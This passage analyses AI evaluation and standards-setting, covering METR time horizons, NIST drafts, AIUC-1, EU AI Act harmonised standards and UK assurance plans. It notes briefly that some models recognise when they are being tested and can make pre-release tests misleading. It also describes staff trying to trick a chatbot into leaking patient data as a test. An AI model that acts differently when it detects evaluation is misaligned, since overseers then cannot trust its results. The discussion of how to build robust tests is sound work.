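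Equal multiples of task length aren't equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Because this range is below one hour, the finding casts more doubt on the growth in AI time horizons before March 2025 than on the growth since.

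A larger problem is that METR's tasks are tidy, with clear instructions and answers that software can usually check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, and the extrapolations were 33 and 41 times as long. These figures use a stricter success rate than the 27-hour figure, so they aren't directly comparable with it, but they suggest that capabilities on tidy tasks far exceed usefulness in daily work.

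METR also tested models on tasks that require judgement, including designing new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Faisal adds that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. So AI can't yet be relied on to write replacement tests as fast as its progress makes the old ones obsolete, though that may change.

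Some standards remain useful even as models change quickly. The definition of an audit doesn't depend on the length of the software tasks a model can complete, and neither does the rule that evaluators should report how uncertain their results are. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small AI tests, dates from 1927. Lists of test questions, difficulty levels and pass marks tied to current models become outdated much faster.

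### Zero drafts

In March 2025, NIST started a pilot project to give standards committees a better starting point by writing "zero drafts", which are thorough proposals prepared with public input before the formal process begins. NIST first suggests topics and asks people which to prioritise and what to cover. For each topic it chooses, it publishes a concept paper or outline, takes comments, writes a full draft and revises it in further rounds. It then submits the final version to a standards body as a proposal for a new standard.

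NIST chose two topics. One is public documentation of models and datasets, including lists of facts that developers should or could disclose. The other is testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it suits its intended use. A notice from NIST (2025) describes the planned TEVV document as an overarching framework that would fit around ISO/IEC's existing and future standards on AI testing.

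In July 2026, NIST released the first full draft on documentation, with comments open until September 16, and said that the next version might be the last. The TEVV document was still an outline at the end of July, almost a year after NIST had stopped taking comments on it for the first draft. By then, sixteen months after the project began, neither document had gone to a standards body, though the one on documentation could soon enter that slow process.

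A zero draft could still save time later. If the text is good, the working group has less to write and the committee may need fewer rounds of comment. But voting takes as long as before, and members can rewrite anything they dislike. NIST expects the drafts to change. European standards bodies have gone further and shortened parts of the formal process for the standards that support the EU's AI Act.

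The drawback of this approach is that a US government agency frames the discussion before other countries join it. Anyone can send NIST comments, but NIST decides which ones to accept. By the time experts from other countries see the text in a working group, its structure will be hard to change, so a country that would have started from a different question may end up only editing NIST's draft.

### Tests that organisations build themselves

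NIST has also proposed a method that organisations can use before there is agreement on tests. In August 2026, it released a draft, the TEVV-Athlon Framework (AI 200-2), and took comments until October 6. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. The organisation decides which qualities to measure, then puts the AI system through "events" that generate data about them. The framework covers older statistical models as well as language models and agents.

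The hospital's doctors might grade a set of patients' messages in one event, and its staff might spend an afternoon trying to trick the chatbot into revealing someone's appointment in another. If patients start sending photographs of rashes next year, the hospital can add an event for that without asking anyone's permission, so the framework suits rapid change better than a fixed list of tests does.

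But it gives up much of what a standard is for. In a decathlon, everyone competes in the same ten events, so the scores can be compared. Two hospitals that build their own TEVV-Athlons may choose different events and pass marks, so a chatbot that passes at one could fail at the other. Each would also have to pay to design its test, which takes expertise a small hospital may not have. If it asks the supplier for help, the supplier ends up influencing the test of its own product.

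ANSI reports that NIST wants to hear from people who read evaluation reports, such as procurement staff, as well as from people who run tests. The readers' answers may matter most on this point, since they would have to compare results from assessments with different events.

### A private standard for AI agents

A private company can change its own standard at any time. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and plans to update it every quarter. On that schedule, AIUC would issue twelve updates in the time ISO normally allows for one standard. A new kind of attack on agents could lead to a new requirement within months.

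In October 2026 AIUC partnered with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), and the two now offer a combined assessment for AI agents (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). SOC 2 is the AICPA's framework for reports on how a service company protects its customers' data and keeps its systems running. Many business customers already ask suppliers for a SOC 2 report, which gives AIUC-1 a route into procurement departments. The partners call the combined assessment the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026).

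Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, has since built AIUC-1 into its product, and the accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced in November that it had become a fully accredited AIUC-1 assessor. These moves suggest commercial interest, but they don't show that certified agents cause less harm.

AIUC-1's speed also has drawbacks. No national bodies vote on the standard, and critics have a few weeks to object to a new requirement, compared with months at ISO. Two agents with the same certificate may have met different requirements if one was certified in January and the other in October, so a buyer has to check the version. AIUC also has a commercial interest in the standard's success. It insures AI agents, so it would lose money if certified agents kept failing, which gives it a reason to make the requirements effective. But it would also lose customers if the requirements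 were too hard to meet. Outsiders could judge which incentive is stronger if AIUC published its insurance claims alongside the certification results.

### Stable principles and changing tests

A popular compromise is to put lasting principles in the main text of a standard and the tests in annexes that are easier to update. The standard might require evaluators to use messages typical of the patients who will use the chatbot. An annex would specify how many messages to use, which groups they should come from, and what counts as an acceptable reply.

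METR's experience offers some support. Its definition of a time horizon has stayed the same since March 2025, while the tasks have changed at least twice. METR has kept results from its old and new task sets available side by side, so readers can see how much difference the change made. But it acknowledged that the new tasks slightly changed the quantity it was estimating, which usually happens when a test changes, even if the principle behind it stays the same.

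In an ISO standard, an annex that contains requirements is part of the standard, and changing it takes a vote. Moving tests to an annex therefore saves little time unless a smaller group can update them separately. ISO allows this for some standards. For example, a maintenance agency adds to the list of currency codes, such as EUR and JPY, when a country introduces a new currency. This works because hardly anyone disputes whether a currency exists. A change to a chatbot test, however, could decide which companies can sell to hospitals, so the group that controls the annex would have most of the power that the voting rules were meant to spread.

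Without an up-to-date annex, the principles may be too general to assess a system reliably. Two competent assessors could both follow a rule to use "typical" messages and reach opposite verdicts on the same chatbot. NIST's TEVV outline leaves out specific test methods, which should keep it current for longer, but a hospital couldn't use it to decide whether a chatbot passes.

Principles can also go out of date, often because of an assumption that nobody thought to write down. A sensible rule from 2020 might have required testing under realistic conditions before release. It would have assumed that the system would not detect the test and would not change after release. Both assumptions are false for many current systems.

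The arrangement seems most workable if each annex has a version number and an expiry date, and if assessors keep running some of the old tests alongside the new ones for a while. Buyers could then tell which tests a product passed and compare it with earlier products. The expiry date would at least stop suppliers from citing a test that the best models had all passed a year earlier.

### Standards that come too early

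People want NIST to help produce AI standards quickly, because the needs are urgent and different countries or industries may otherwise adopt different approaches, but they also want the rigour of the usual process, and it is hard to provide both. For its zero drafts, NIST looks for topics that have a body of scientific work behind them and are mature enough to standardise. Much AI testing would struggle to qualify, given that few of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed used even basic statistics. If a committee had adopted τ-bench's airline tasks as a standard test before anyone checked them, suppliers would have had to optimise their agents for a test in which almost half the tasks were faulty.

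A weak standard can be hard to remove once companies have spent money to meet it, assessors have built a business around it and contracts refer to it by number. The four-fifths rule for hiring, though not an ISO standard, shows how long a threshold can last. People still apply it to AI tools almost half a century after US regulators set it, even though it covers only selection rates.

The same rule is also the best argument against waiting. For all its faults, it gives employers a figure to hold suppliers to and gives applicants grounds for a complaint. Without it, each supplier could choose a definition of fairness that its own product met. The hospital is in that position now with medical chatbots. Until there is an agreed way to test them, it has to choose between relying on a supplier's exam score and paying for an expensive study of its own. Suppliers lose out too, because a company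 with a safer chatbot has no accepted way to prove it.

The harm an early standard does depends on what it contains. A standard for documentation, like the one NIST is drafting, carries little risk. If every supplier had to state which model version, settings and questions produced a score, the hospital could spot a weak test, and the information would still be useful after better tests arrived. An early pass mark is more dangerous, because suppliers will aim for it and buyers may stop asking questions once a product reaches it. The danger grows when a law presumes that companies meeting the standard comply with the law.

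## European standards with legal force under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains such a presumption. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and sets broad duties for "high-risk" systems, those that could do significant harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The supplier of a CV-ranking tool, which is high-risk because it is used in hiring, will have to use suitable data, keep logs, let people oversee the results and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act doesn't specify what level is appropriate for ranking job applicants. It leaves such details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

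Since 1985, the EU has regulated many products by having politicians agree on "essential requirements" and technical committees work out how to meet them. This method is harder to apply to AI than to products such as kettles, because the committees now have to turn fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination, into something an engineer can check.

### From a legal duty to a cited standard

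The process starts with a standardisation request, in which the European Commission states the legal requirements that the new standards should cover. In its answers to common questions, the Commission lists the ten areas it chose for the AI Act: risk management, data, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cyber security, quality management and conformity assessment.

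CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's three recognised standards bodies, accepted the request. They had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Its experts come from more than 20 countries and join through their national standards bodies. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that seven of its officials can attend as observers. They explain the law and point out problems, but they don't draft the standards. The committee works by consensus, much as ISO's committees do, and each draft goes to a public enquiry.

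Some duties are easier than others to turn into checks. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), suggests that a logging standard could set a minimum list of items to record, such as times, version numbers and users' actions. An inspector could then check a log for these items. Accuracy is harder to check this way. The JRC doubted that a standard could set measures and thresholds for every kind of high-risk system, and wanted the standards to specify how a provider must choose and justify its own. The supplier of the ranking tool would still choose its own pass mark, but would have to defend the choice.

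Once CEN and CENELEC have published a standard, the Commission reviews it against the Act and the request, using a checklist agreed with the two bodies. For example, requirements should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests should be reproducible. A standard that lets providers choose their own thresholds has difficulty satisfying the checklist. About a dozen officials tried the checklist on all the drafts in February 2025, and the level of technical detail was one of the main problems they found.

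If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, with an annex that matches clauses of the standard to requirements in the Act. This citation creates the presumption of conformity. A system that complies with the standard is presumed to meet the matching requirements, and an authority that disagrees must prove otherwise.

A ranking tool could select men on merit and women at random and still pass a bias standard that tests only selection rates. If that standard were cited and the provider had followed it, a regulator would have to show that the tool broke the law despite passing the test. The European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. Providers can also demonstrate compliance without following the standards, but they then don't get the presumption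 of conformity.

### When a provider can assess itself

A provider must complete a conformity assessment before it puts a high-risk system on the market. Article 43 of the Act determines who carries out the assessment. In some cases the assessor must be a notified body, which is an independent organisation that a member state has designated.

| Type of high-risk system | Example | Who assesses it | When the duties start |
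|---|---|---|---|
| Listed sensitive uses, apart from biometrics | A tool that ranks CVs | The provider | December 2, 2027 |
| Biometric systems | A system that identifies people by their faces | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety laws already cover | Software in a medical device | Whoever the product law requires | August 2, 2028 |

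The supplier of the ranking tool therefore does not have to show the tool to an outside assessor before selling it. The supplier checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documents with the Act's requirements, confirms that it built the tool as documented, and signs a declaration. This is first-party assessment, which CDEI thought outsiders would often have reason to doubt. A harmonised standard would at least give the supplier's engineers, and any regulator who later questioned them, the same list of things to check.

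Standards matter more for the other two types, because they can determine whether a provider needs an outside assessor. A maker of face recognition software can do its own assessment only if it has applied harmonised standards or "common specifications", which are requirements the Commission may write itself. Some product laws also let manufacturers avoid third-party assessment if they follow harmonised standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, keeps that option for products containing high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer also follows standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the system. No such set exists yet, so if the duties for biometric systems had started in August 2026, every provider of these systems would have needed a notified body.

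The medical chatbot would probably take the product route. If it counts as a medical device that needs third-party assessment, it is also a high-risk AI system, and one notified body can assess it against both the medical device and AI requirements. To avoid a shortage of assessors, the 2026 regulation lets bodies that already assess products under other EU laws check AI requirements too, if they have shown they meet certain conditions. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028.

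An assessment stops being valid after a "substantial modification", and the provider has to do another. Changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. A supplier that moves its ranking tool to a new language model every few months may need a new assessment each time, depending on whether the switch counts as a substantial modification.

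### Two missed deadlines

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was published. JTC 21 therefore began work from a proposal that politicians were still changing. CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline for the standards.

The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), slides from a September briefing of member states by JTC 21's secretariat, gives several reasons. The subject was complex and new, consensus took time, and many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. The JRC had already observed in 2024 that the committee found it hard to agree on which standards to write and what they should cover.

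In June 2025 the Commission renewed its standards request to match the final law. The slides give the new deadline as August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing for its members, gives August 2025, but this must be an error, since the slides date from September 2025 and show the deadline as still to come. The first high-risk duties were also due to start in August 2026, so companies would have had no time to apply the standards beforehand even if the committee had met its deadline. The slides projected the first standards for the second half of 2026.

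CEN and CENELEC had adopted one standard, EN 18286 on quality management, when the new deadline arrived. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* dates the adoption to July 12, 2026.

By then the EU had decided to delay the duties through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The official text records the Parliament's position on June 16, 2026 and the Council's decision on June 29, although the Parliament's briefing gives May 29 as the adoption date. The regulation is dated July 8, appeared in the Official Journal on July 24 and took effect on July 27, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun.

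The Omnibus postponed the duties for the listed sensitive uses by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2, 2028. The Omnibus's preamble attributes the postponement to the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities, and argues that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs without justification.

### What EN 18286 covers

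EN 18286 sets requirements for the quality management systems of organisations in any sector that provide AI systems, mainly high-risk ones. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life, and links it especially to Article 17 of the Act.

Under Article 17, the supplier of the ranking tool needs written procedures for designing the tool, testing it before, during and after development, and managing its data. It must plan how to handle modifications, monitor the tool once employers are using it, and report serious incidents. It also has to keep records and state which managers and staff are responsible for what. An auditor can check each of these by asking for the procedure and for evidence that people follow it.

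This sounds much like ISO/IEC 42001, and the Commission considered whether that international standard would be enough. It decided against it because the two differ in their purpose and in what they mean by "risk". The JRC explains that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act is meant to protect other people. Under the first approach, a supplier might treat a biased shortlist as a threat to its reputation and weigh that against the cost of a remedy. Under the Act, the supplier must manage the harm to the rejected applicants, even if nobody ever finds out about it.

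Like ISO/IEC 42001, however, the new standard is limited because it covers the organisation rather than the product. It requires a procedure for managing risks, but a separate standard is meant to define good risk management. JTC 21 is also working on standards for a "trustworthiness framework", cyber security, conformity assessment, datasets, bias and computer vision. According to the Parliament's briefing, all of these were still in development on October 21, 2026. Suppliers therefore have no official standard for the tests themselves, only for how to organise them.

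EN 18286 has legal force. The Commission cited it on October 14, 2026, through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, as Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records. Accounts from earlier that year describe the standard as uncited, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) said that the Commission was expected to cite it later in the year. The resulting presumption of conformity will have little practical effect until the duties it covers start to apply.

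CEN and CENELEC were about to open the public enquiry on EN 18286 in October 2025, and the standard was cited about a year later. If the other standards take about as long, any draft that hasn't reached its enquiry by the end of 2026 will be too late for December 2027. A draft that only just meets that date will leave companies almost no time to redesign their products around it.

### The fast track

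CEN and CENELEC had tried to avoid this. Their technical boards met on October 14–16, 2025, and adopted a package of measures intended to make the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls the package exceptional.

The boards asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee. The group would finish six of the most delayed drafts and send them to the working groups for information and final comments. Each draft would then go to public enquiry as usual. If the result was positive, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and publish the standard. They would deal with the comments from the enquiry in the next version, which JTC 21 would begin preparing immediately after publication.

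This could weaken the consensus on which a standard's authority rests. Skipping the last vote probably does less harm than putting off the comments, since ISO allows it too and national bodies can still reject a draft at the enquiry. But a trade union might point out during the enquiry that a draft test for bias measures only selection rates. If enough national bodies approved the draft anyway, the published standard would still have the fault. The Commission might then cite it, and suppliers could rely on it until a corrected version had been drafted, put out to enquiry, reviewed and cited. National bodies that agreed with the union could vote against the draft, but that would delay a standard their own companies were waiting for.

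CEN and CENELEC reply that the measures are temporary, that the enquiry remains open to everyone, and that they consulted the organisations representing small firms, consumers, workers and environmental groups. As a further safeguard, the Commission reviews standards and can refuse to cite a bad one, but it would have to do so under the same time pressure that led to the fast track.

The harm from the shortcut will depend on the subject. An incomplete list of log entries can be corrected later, in a second edition. But if the drafters of a test for discrimination miss something, the people who comment at the enquiry may be the only ones to notice, and the first edition could determine which tools employers use for years.

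### The Ombudsman's inquiry

A small drafting group also makes it more important to know who the drafters are. In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies corporate lobbying, asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of one working group. In July, before the Commission had answered, the campaign group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It argued that large technology companies dominated the committee. It wanted the affiliations and minutes made public and consultants to name the clients they represented. In August the Commission replied to the May request that it didn't hold the documents.

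The dispute is partly about when a standard becomes law. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that cited harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public has a right to see them. The Commission argued that this right doesn't extend to drafts and minutes, which have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In a letter of April 30, 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public interest might require releasing such documents (European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026)).

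On the question of dominance, the Commission cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. It found that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the results are on an internal platform that shows only which national body appointed each expert. An "independent" may also be a consultant with a client. A head count also does not measure influence, since an expert whose employer pays for full-time standards work can draft far more text than one from a charity who attends only when time allows.

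The Commission does fund groups that represent consumers and workers. It gives the consumer body ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for all its work on standards, and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and an organisation for small businesses leads the working group that produced EN 18286.

Corporate Europe Observatory also proposed adopting the rules that apply to the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude all companies that make AI systems and lose their technical knowledge. That is a good reason to let interested parties take part, but it doesn't justify keeping their affiliations secret. Readers can examine a chatbot test more carefully if they know that a chatbot company's employee drafted it.

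Anjinho closed the case on November 25, 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she stressed that the procedures for writing standards so important to EU law should be transparent, and suggested ways for the Commission to encourage the standards bodies to make them more so. Her office announced the outcome on November 27 in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Commission does not appear to have replied publicly by early December.

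The EU may soon be able to settle the matter in law. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace the one from 2012 (Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). Its aims include faster standards development and better representation of smaller companies, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

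### A code of practice without the presumption

By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Their developers can instead sign a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, less than a year after the Act entered into force. The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025.

The code can be specific about who does what. Its eighth commitment covers responsibility for "systemic" risks, the large-scale dangers that the most capable models may pose. A company must assign four roles: overseeing these risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance about that management. It must also give the people in these roles enough money, staff, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk. These requirements are still open to interpretation.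 The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published 15 months after the code, is entirely about how to interpret this commitment.

The code gives no presumption of conformity. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus states this and describes the legal effect of such codes as limited. Developers may show that they meet their duties by relying on a code that has been judged adequate, but the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, doesn't have to presume that a signatory complies.

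This weaker effect has an advantage for a technology whose tests go out of date within months. If a model recognises that it is being tested, or a benchmark turns out to have faulty answers, the AI Office can discount a signatory's good results without first having to rebut a presumption of conformity. But developers have less certainty, because a company that has done everything in the code may still have to argue about whether it was enough.

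### Whether the duties should have waited

The case for postponing the high-risk duties is that companies would otherwise have had to meet them in August 2026, before the standards were ready. A small supplier of hiring software would have had to decide for itself what "appropriate" accuracy meant, document the decision and sign a declaration, knowing that an authority might later disagree. In several countries, that authority might not have been ready to answer questions. A large competitor could have paid lawyers to make the same judgment. Countries might also have interpreted the duties differently, and companies might have had to rebuild their procedures when the standards appeared.

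The argument is strongest for biometric systems, because the Act ties the choice of assessor to the existence of standards. Without standards, even a careful provider would have had to wait for a notified body to assess its system. The argument is weaker for hiring tools, because their providers assess themselves whether or not standards exist. The duties come from the Act, and the standards are only one way of meeting them. Developers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since August 2025 without any harmonised standards, though they did have the code of practice.

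The delay also leaves applicants rejected by a faulty tool without the protection of these duties for 16 more months, though ordinary discrimination law still applies. It also lets more systems qualify for a lasting exemption. A system already on the market when the duties start doesn't have to meet them until its design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities are an exception and have a separate deadline. Suppliers now have until December 2027 to put a product on the market under this exemption. They then have a reason to avoid significant design changes, even if a newer model would treat applicants more fairly.

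The delay also weakens the incentive to meet deadlines. Companies that prepared for August 2026 paid for work that their competitors could put off. Some of the companies that gain from a later start also employ experts on JTC 21, the committee whose lateness led to the delay. There is no evidence that anyone slowed the committee down on purpose, and the ordinary explanations are convincing enough. But JTC 21 has less reason to take the next deadline seriously after seeing two pass and the law's start date postponed.

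The Commission's original proposal, in November 2025, would have made this worse by tying the start of the duties to a decision that standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. The Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo, a law professor, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus merely gave Brussels more time. On that view, better standards would not solve the problem, regardless of when they arrived.

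The EU could have started the duties on logs, technical documents and quality management before those on accuracy and robustness, but the Omnibus postponed them all together. Keeping logs and technical documents depends little on unfinished tests, and quality management had its own standard within weeks of the original start date. However, a quality system is hard to complete while the standard for risk management is missing.

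The Commission can still reduce the reward for finishing standards late by preparing common specifications, which carry the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard and don't depend on JTC 21. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It was also considering guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance would help suppliers understand their duties, but it wouldn't let a maker of face recognition software assess its own product without a notified body. If the standards for the systems themselves are still missing in mid-2027, only common specifications could allow that before the duties begin, and the Commission would need to have started on them well before then.

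## Who is qualified to assess, and who checks them

EU law will let the supplier of a CV-ranking tool assess its own product, but an employer may still want an outside opinion before buying. In the UK, anyone can sell one, because AI auditors need no licence. Two firms might both offer a "bias audit" for £20,000, though one employs statisticians and employment lawyers and the other has little more than a spreadsheet template. The employer would struggle to tell which was better qualified.

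DSIT addressed this problem in the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025. The roadmap describes the quality of the assurance being sold as unclear, and cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. DSIT considered certifying individual assessors, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting their firms. None of these options would cover the ranking tool itself, because the roadmap leaves out the certification of AI products.

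### Three ways to vouch for an assessor

The table shows the position when the roadmap came out. DSIT identified some of the weaknesses in the third column, and the others follow from what each check covers.

| Route | What someone checks | What it can miss | Readiness in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify or register individuals | An assessor's knowledge, skills and conduct | A good auditor may get too little time or data to do a good audit | No agreed list of skills; at least a year of groundwork to come |
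| Certify methods | Whether a procedure, such as a bias audit, follows a technical standard | The procedure may not suit the tool, or the auditor may carry it out badly | Some standards existed, but few firms had adopted them |
| Accredit firms | Whether an organisation is competent, impartial and consistent | The accreditation may not cover the kind of audit the employer wants | A pilot for certifiers of AI management systems, and little else |

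For individuals, the roadmap separates certification from registration. People earn a certificate by learning a subject and showing that they know it. To register, they must satisfy an industry authority that their skills and experience meet professional standards, as dentists and lawyers do. Registration is probably more useful to employers, because an authority that registers people can usually also remove them from the register.

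Certifying methods would make audits more consistent. BSI already sells a service that tests algorithms and datasets, and uses an ISO/IEC document on bias to standardise its measurements. If every bias auditor followed one certified procedure, two firms auditing the same ranking tool should reach similar results. But certification is slow. The roadmap cites a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. The survey found that approval took six months to a year on average and that the cost deterred many firms. One of METR's task sets for the best models became outdated faster than that, so a procedure for testing them could be obsolete before it was certified. DSIT also worried that certifying methods now would imply a consensus that doesn't exist.

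Accreditation also depends on standards, and DSIT thought it would be hard to write general requirements for assurance firms because their work varies so much. It suggested that firms might have their management systems certified instead. As with suppliers, the certificate would cover a firm's procedures but not the quality of its bias test.

The UK government preferred to start with individuals, mainly because it judged the market too immature for the other two routes, and partly because demand for a profession was growing. A competent person can switch to a better test as soon as one appears, whereas a firm with a certified procedure may have to recertify it. Still, DSIT thought it might be premature to create a regulated professional body straight away. It committed only to the first steps, and suggested auditing as the first specialism because it is more mature than other kinds of assurance.

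Even a qualified auditor can't assess a system without enough information about it. Assurance firms told DSIT that clients often withhold training data and other details for commercial reasons. Some clients instead hand over more than the auditor needs, which puts security and privacy at risk. In its roadmap, DSIT therefore also promised to map what information each kind of assessment requires.

### How many firms there are

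According to the roadmap, 524 companies sold AI assurance in the UK in 2024. They employed about 12,500 people and produced about £1.01 billion in gross value added (sales minus what they bought from other businesses), an average of 24 people and £1.9 million per firm. The roadmap projects that the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption are removed, which would take growth of about 30% a year for eleven years.

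The roadmap doesn't explain how these figures were calculated or what counts as an assurance firm. It mentions an economic analysis of the market and says DSIT's November 2024 analysis identified 161 UK-based assurance firms. The gap between 161 and 524 may be due to foreign companies that sell in the UK, but the roadmap doesn't reconcile the two numbers.

The definition matters because only 84 of the 524 firms are specialists. The rest presumably do other work too, so the £1.01 billion figure depends on how much of a large consultancy's income, for example, the analysts attributed to AI assurance. According to the roadmap, third-party providers are a relatively small part of the market, so an employer looking for an independent auditor has far fewer than 524 firms to choose from. The projection of £18.8 billion by 2035 is more of an ambition than a forecast. It also measures sales rather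 than quality, so the market could reach that size even if its audits failed to find problems.

### The plan after the change of government

The consortium DSIT promised started work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads it, and Emma McGuigan chairs it. BCS lists the other founding organisations as UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society. The remaining members are two independent experts.

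In its first year the consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and requirements on access to information. The code will come with a process for registering people who follow it. The consortium will also make recommendations on data standards and on how the profession should grow. The trade association techUK runs an advisory group of companies alongside it. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) names auditing as the likely starting point for professional certification.

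These organisations know the field, but several could earn money from what they recommend. BCS could run the register, BSI sells certification, and UKAS charges for accreditation. None of the founding members mainly represents workers or consumers, although rejected job applicants have at least as much at stake as the firms that sell audits.

The roadmap also announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways of testing highly capable systems, with applications to open in spring 2026. Most of the money seems to have gone to a single new centre. DSIT's contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), records a direct award to NPL of £10.5 million before tax for the centre, from April 2026 to March 2030. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes the centre as part of the fund. If the whole contract comes out of the fund, almost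 nothing remains for anyone else. The government doesn't appear to have opened a separate grant round by early December 2026, though NPL has said that the centre will offer funding opportunities.

The centre is meant to work on some of the problems that make AI tests hard to trust, such as defining what a test measures and calculating how uncertain the result is. It is at an early stage. In September 2026 it asked the public for evidence on testing, partly to decide which problems to tackle first (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*).

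By then Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, had abolished DSIT, the department behind the plan. *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that most of DSIT's work moved to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Narayan, who had announced the consortium a month earlier, stayed on as AI minister and now attends cabinet. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reports that members pressed the new government to clarify its funding and strategy for AI.

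The plan seems to have survived. The November 10 programme in NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* included a video address from Narayan and a speech by an official from the new department. On November 30, Buckley (2026) wrote in *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* that delivery of the roadmap was "well underway", though Buckley works for techUK, which is helping to deliver it. The government's website now labels the roadmap a publication of the previous administration. The measurement centre has a contract until 2030, but the consortium's code and register will be voluntary and will have less influence if ministers lose interest.

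### What ISO/IEC 42006 asks of certifiers

Accreditation has moved faster than the plan for a profession, at least in one area. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. NABCB, India's accreditation board, reproduces many clauses of both in a checklist for its own assessors, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

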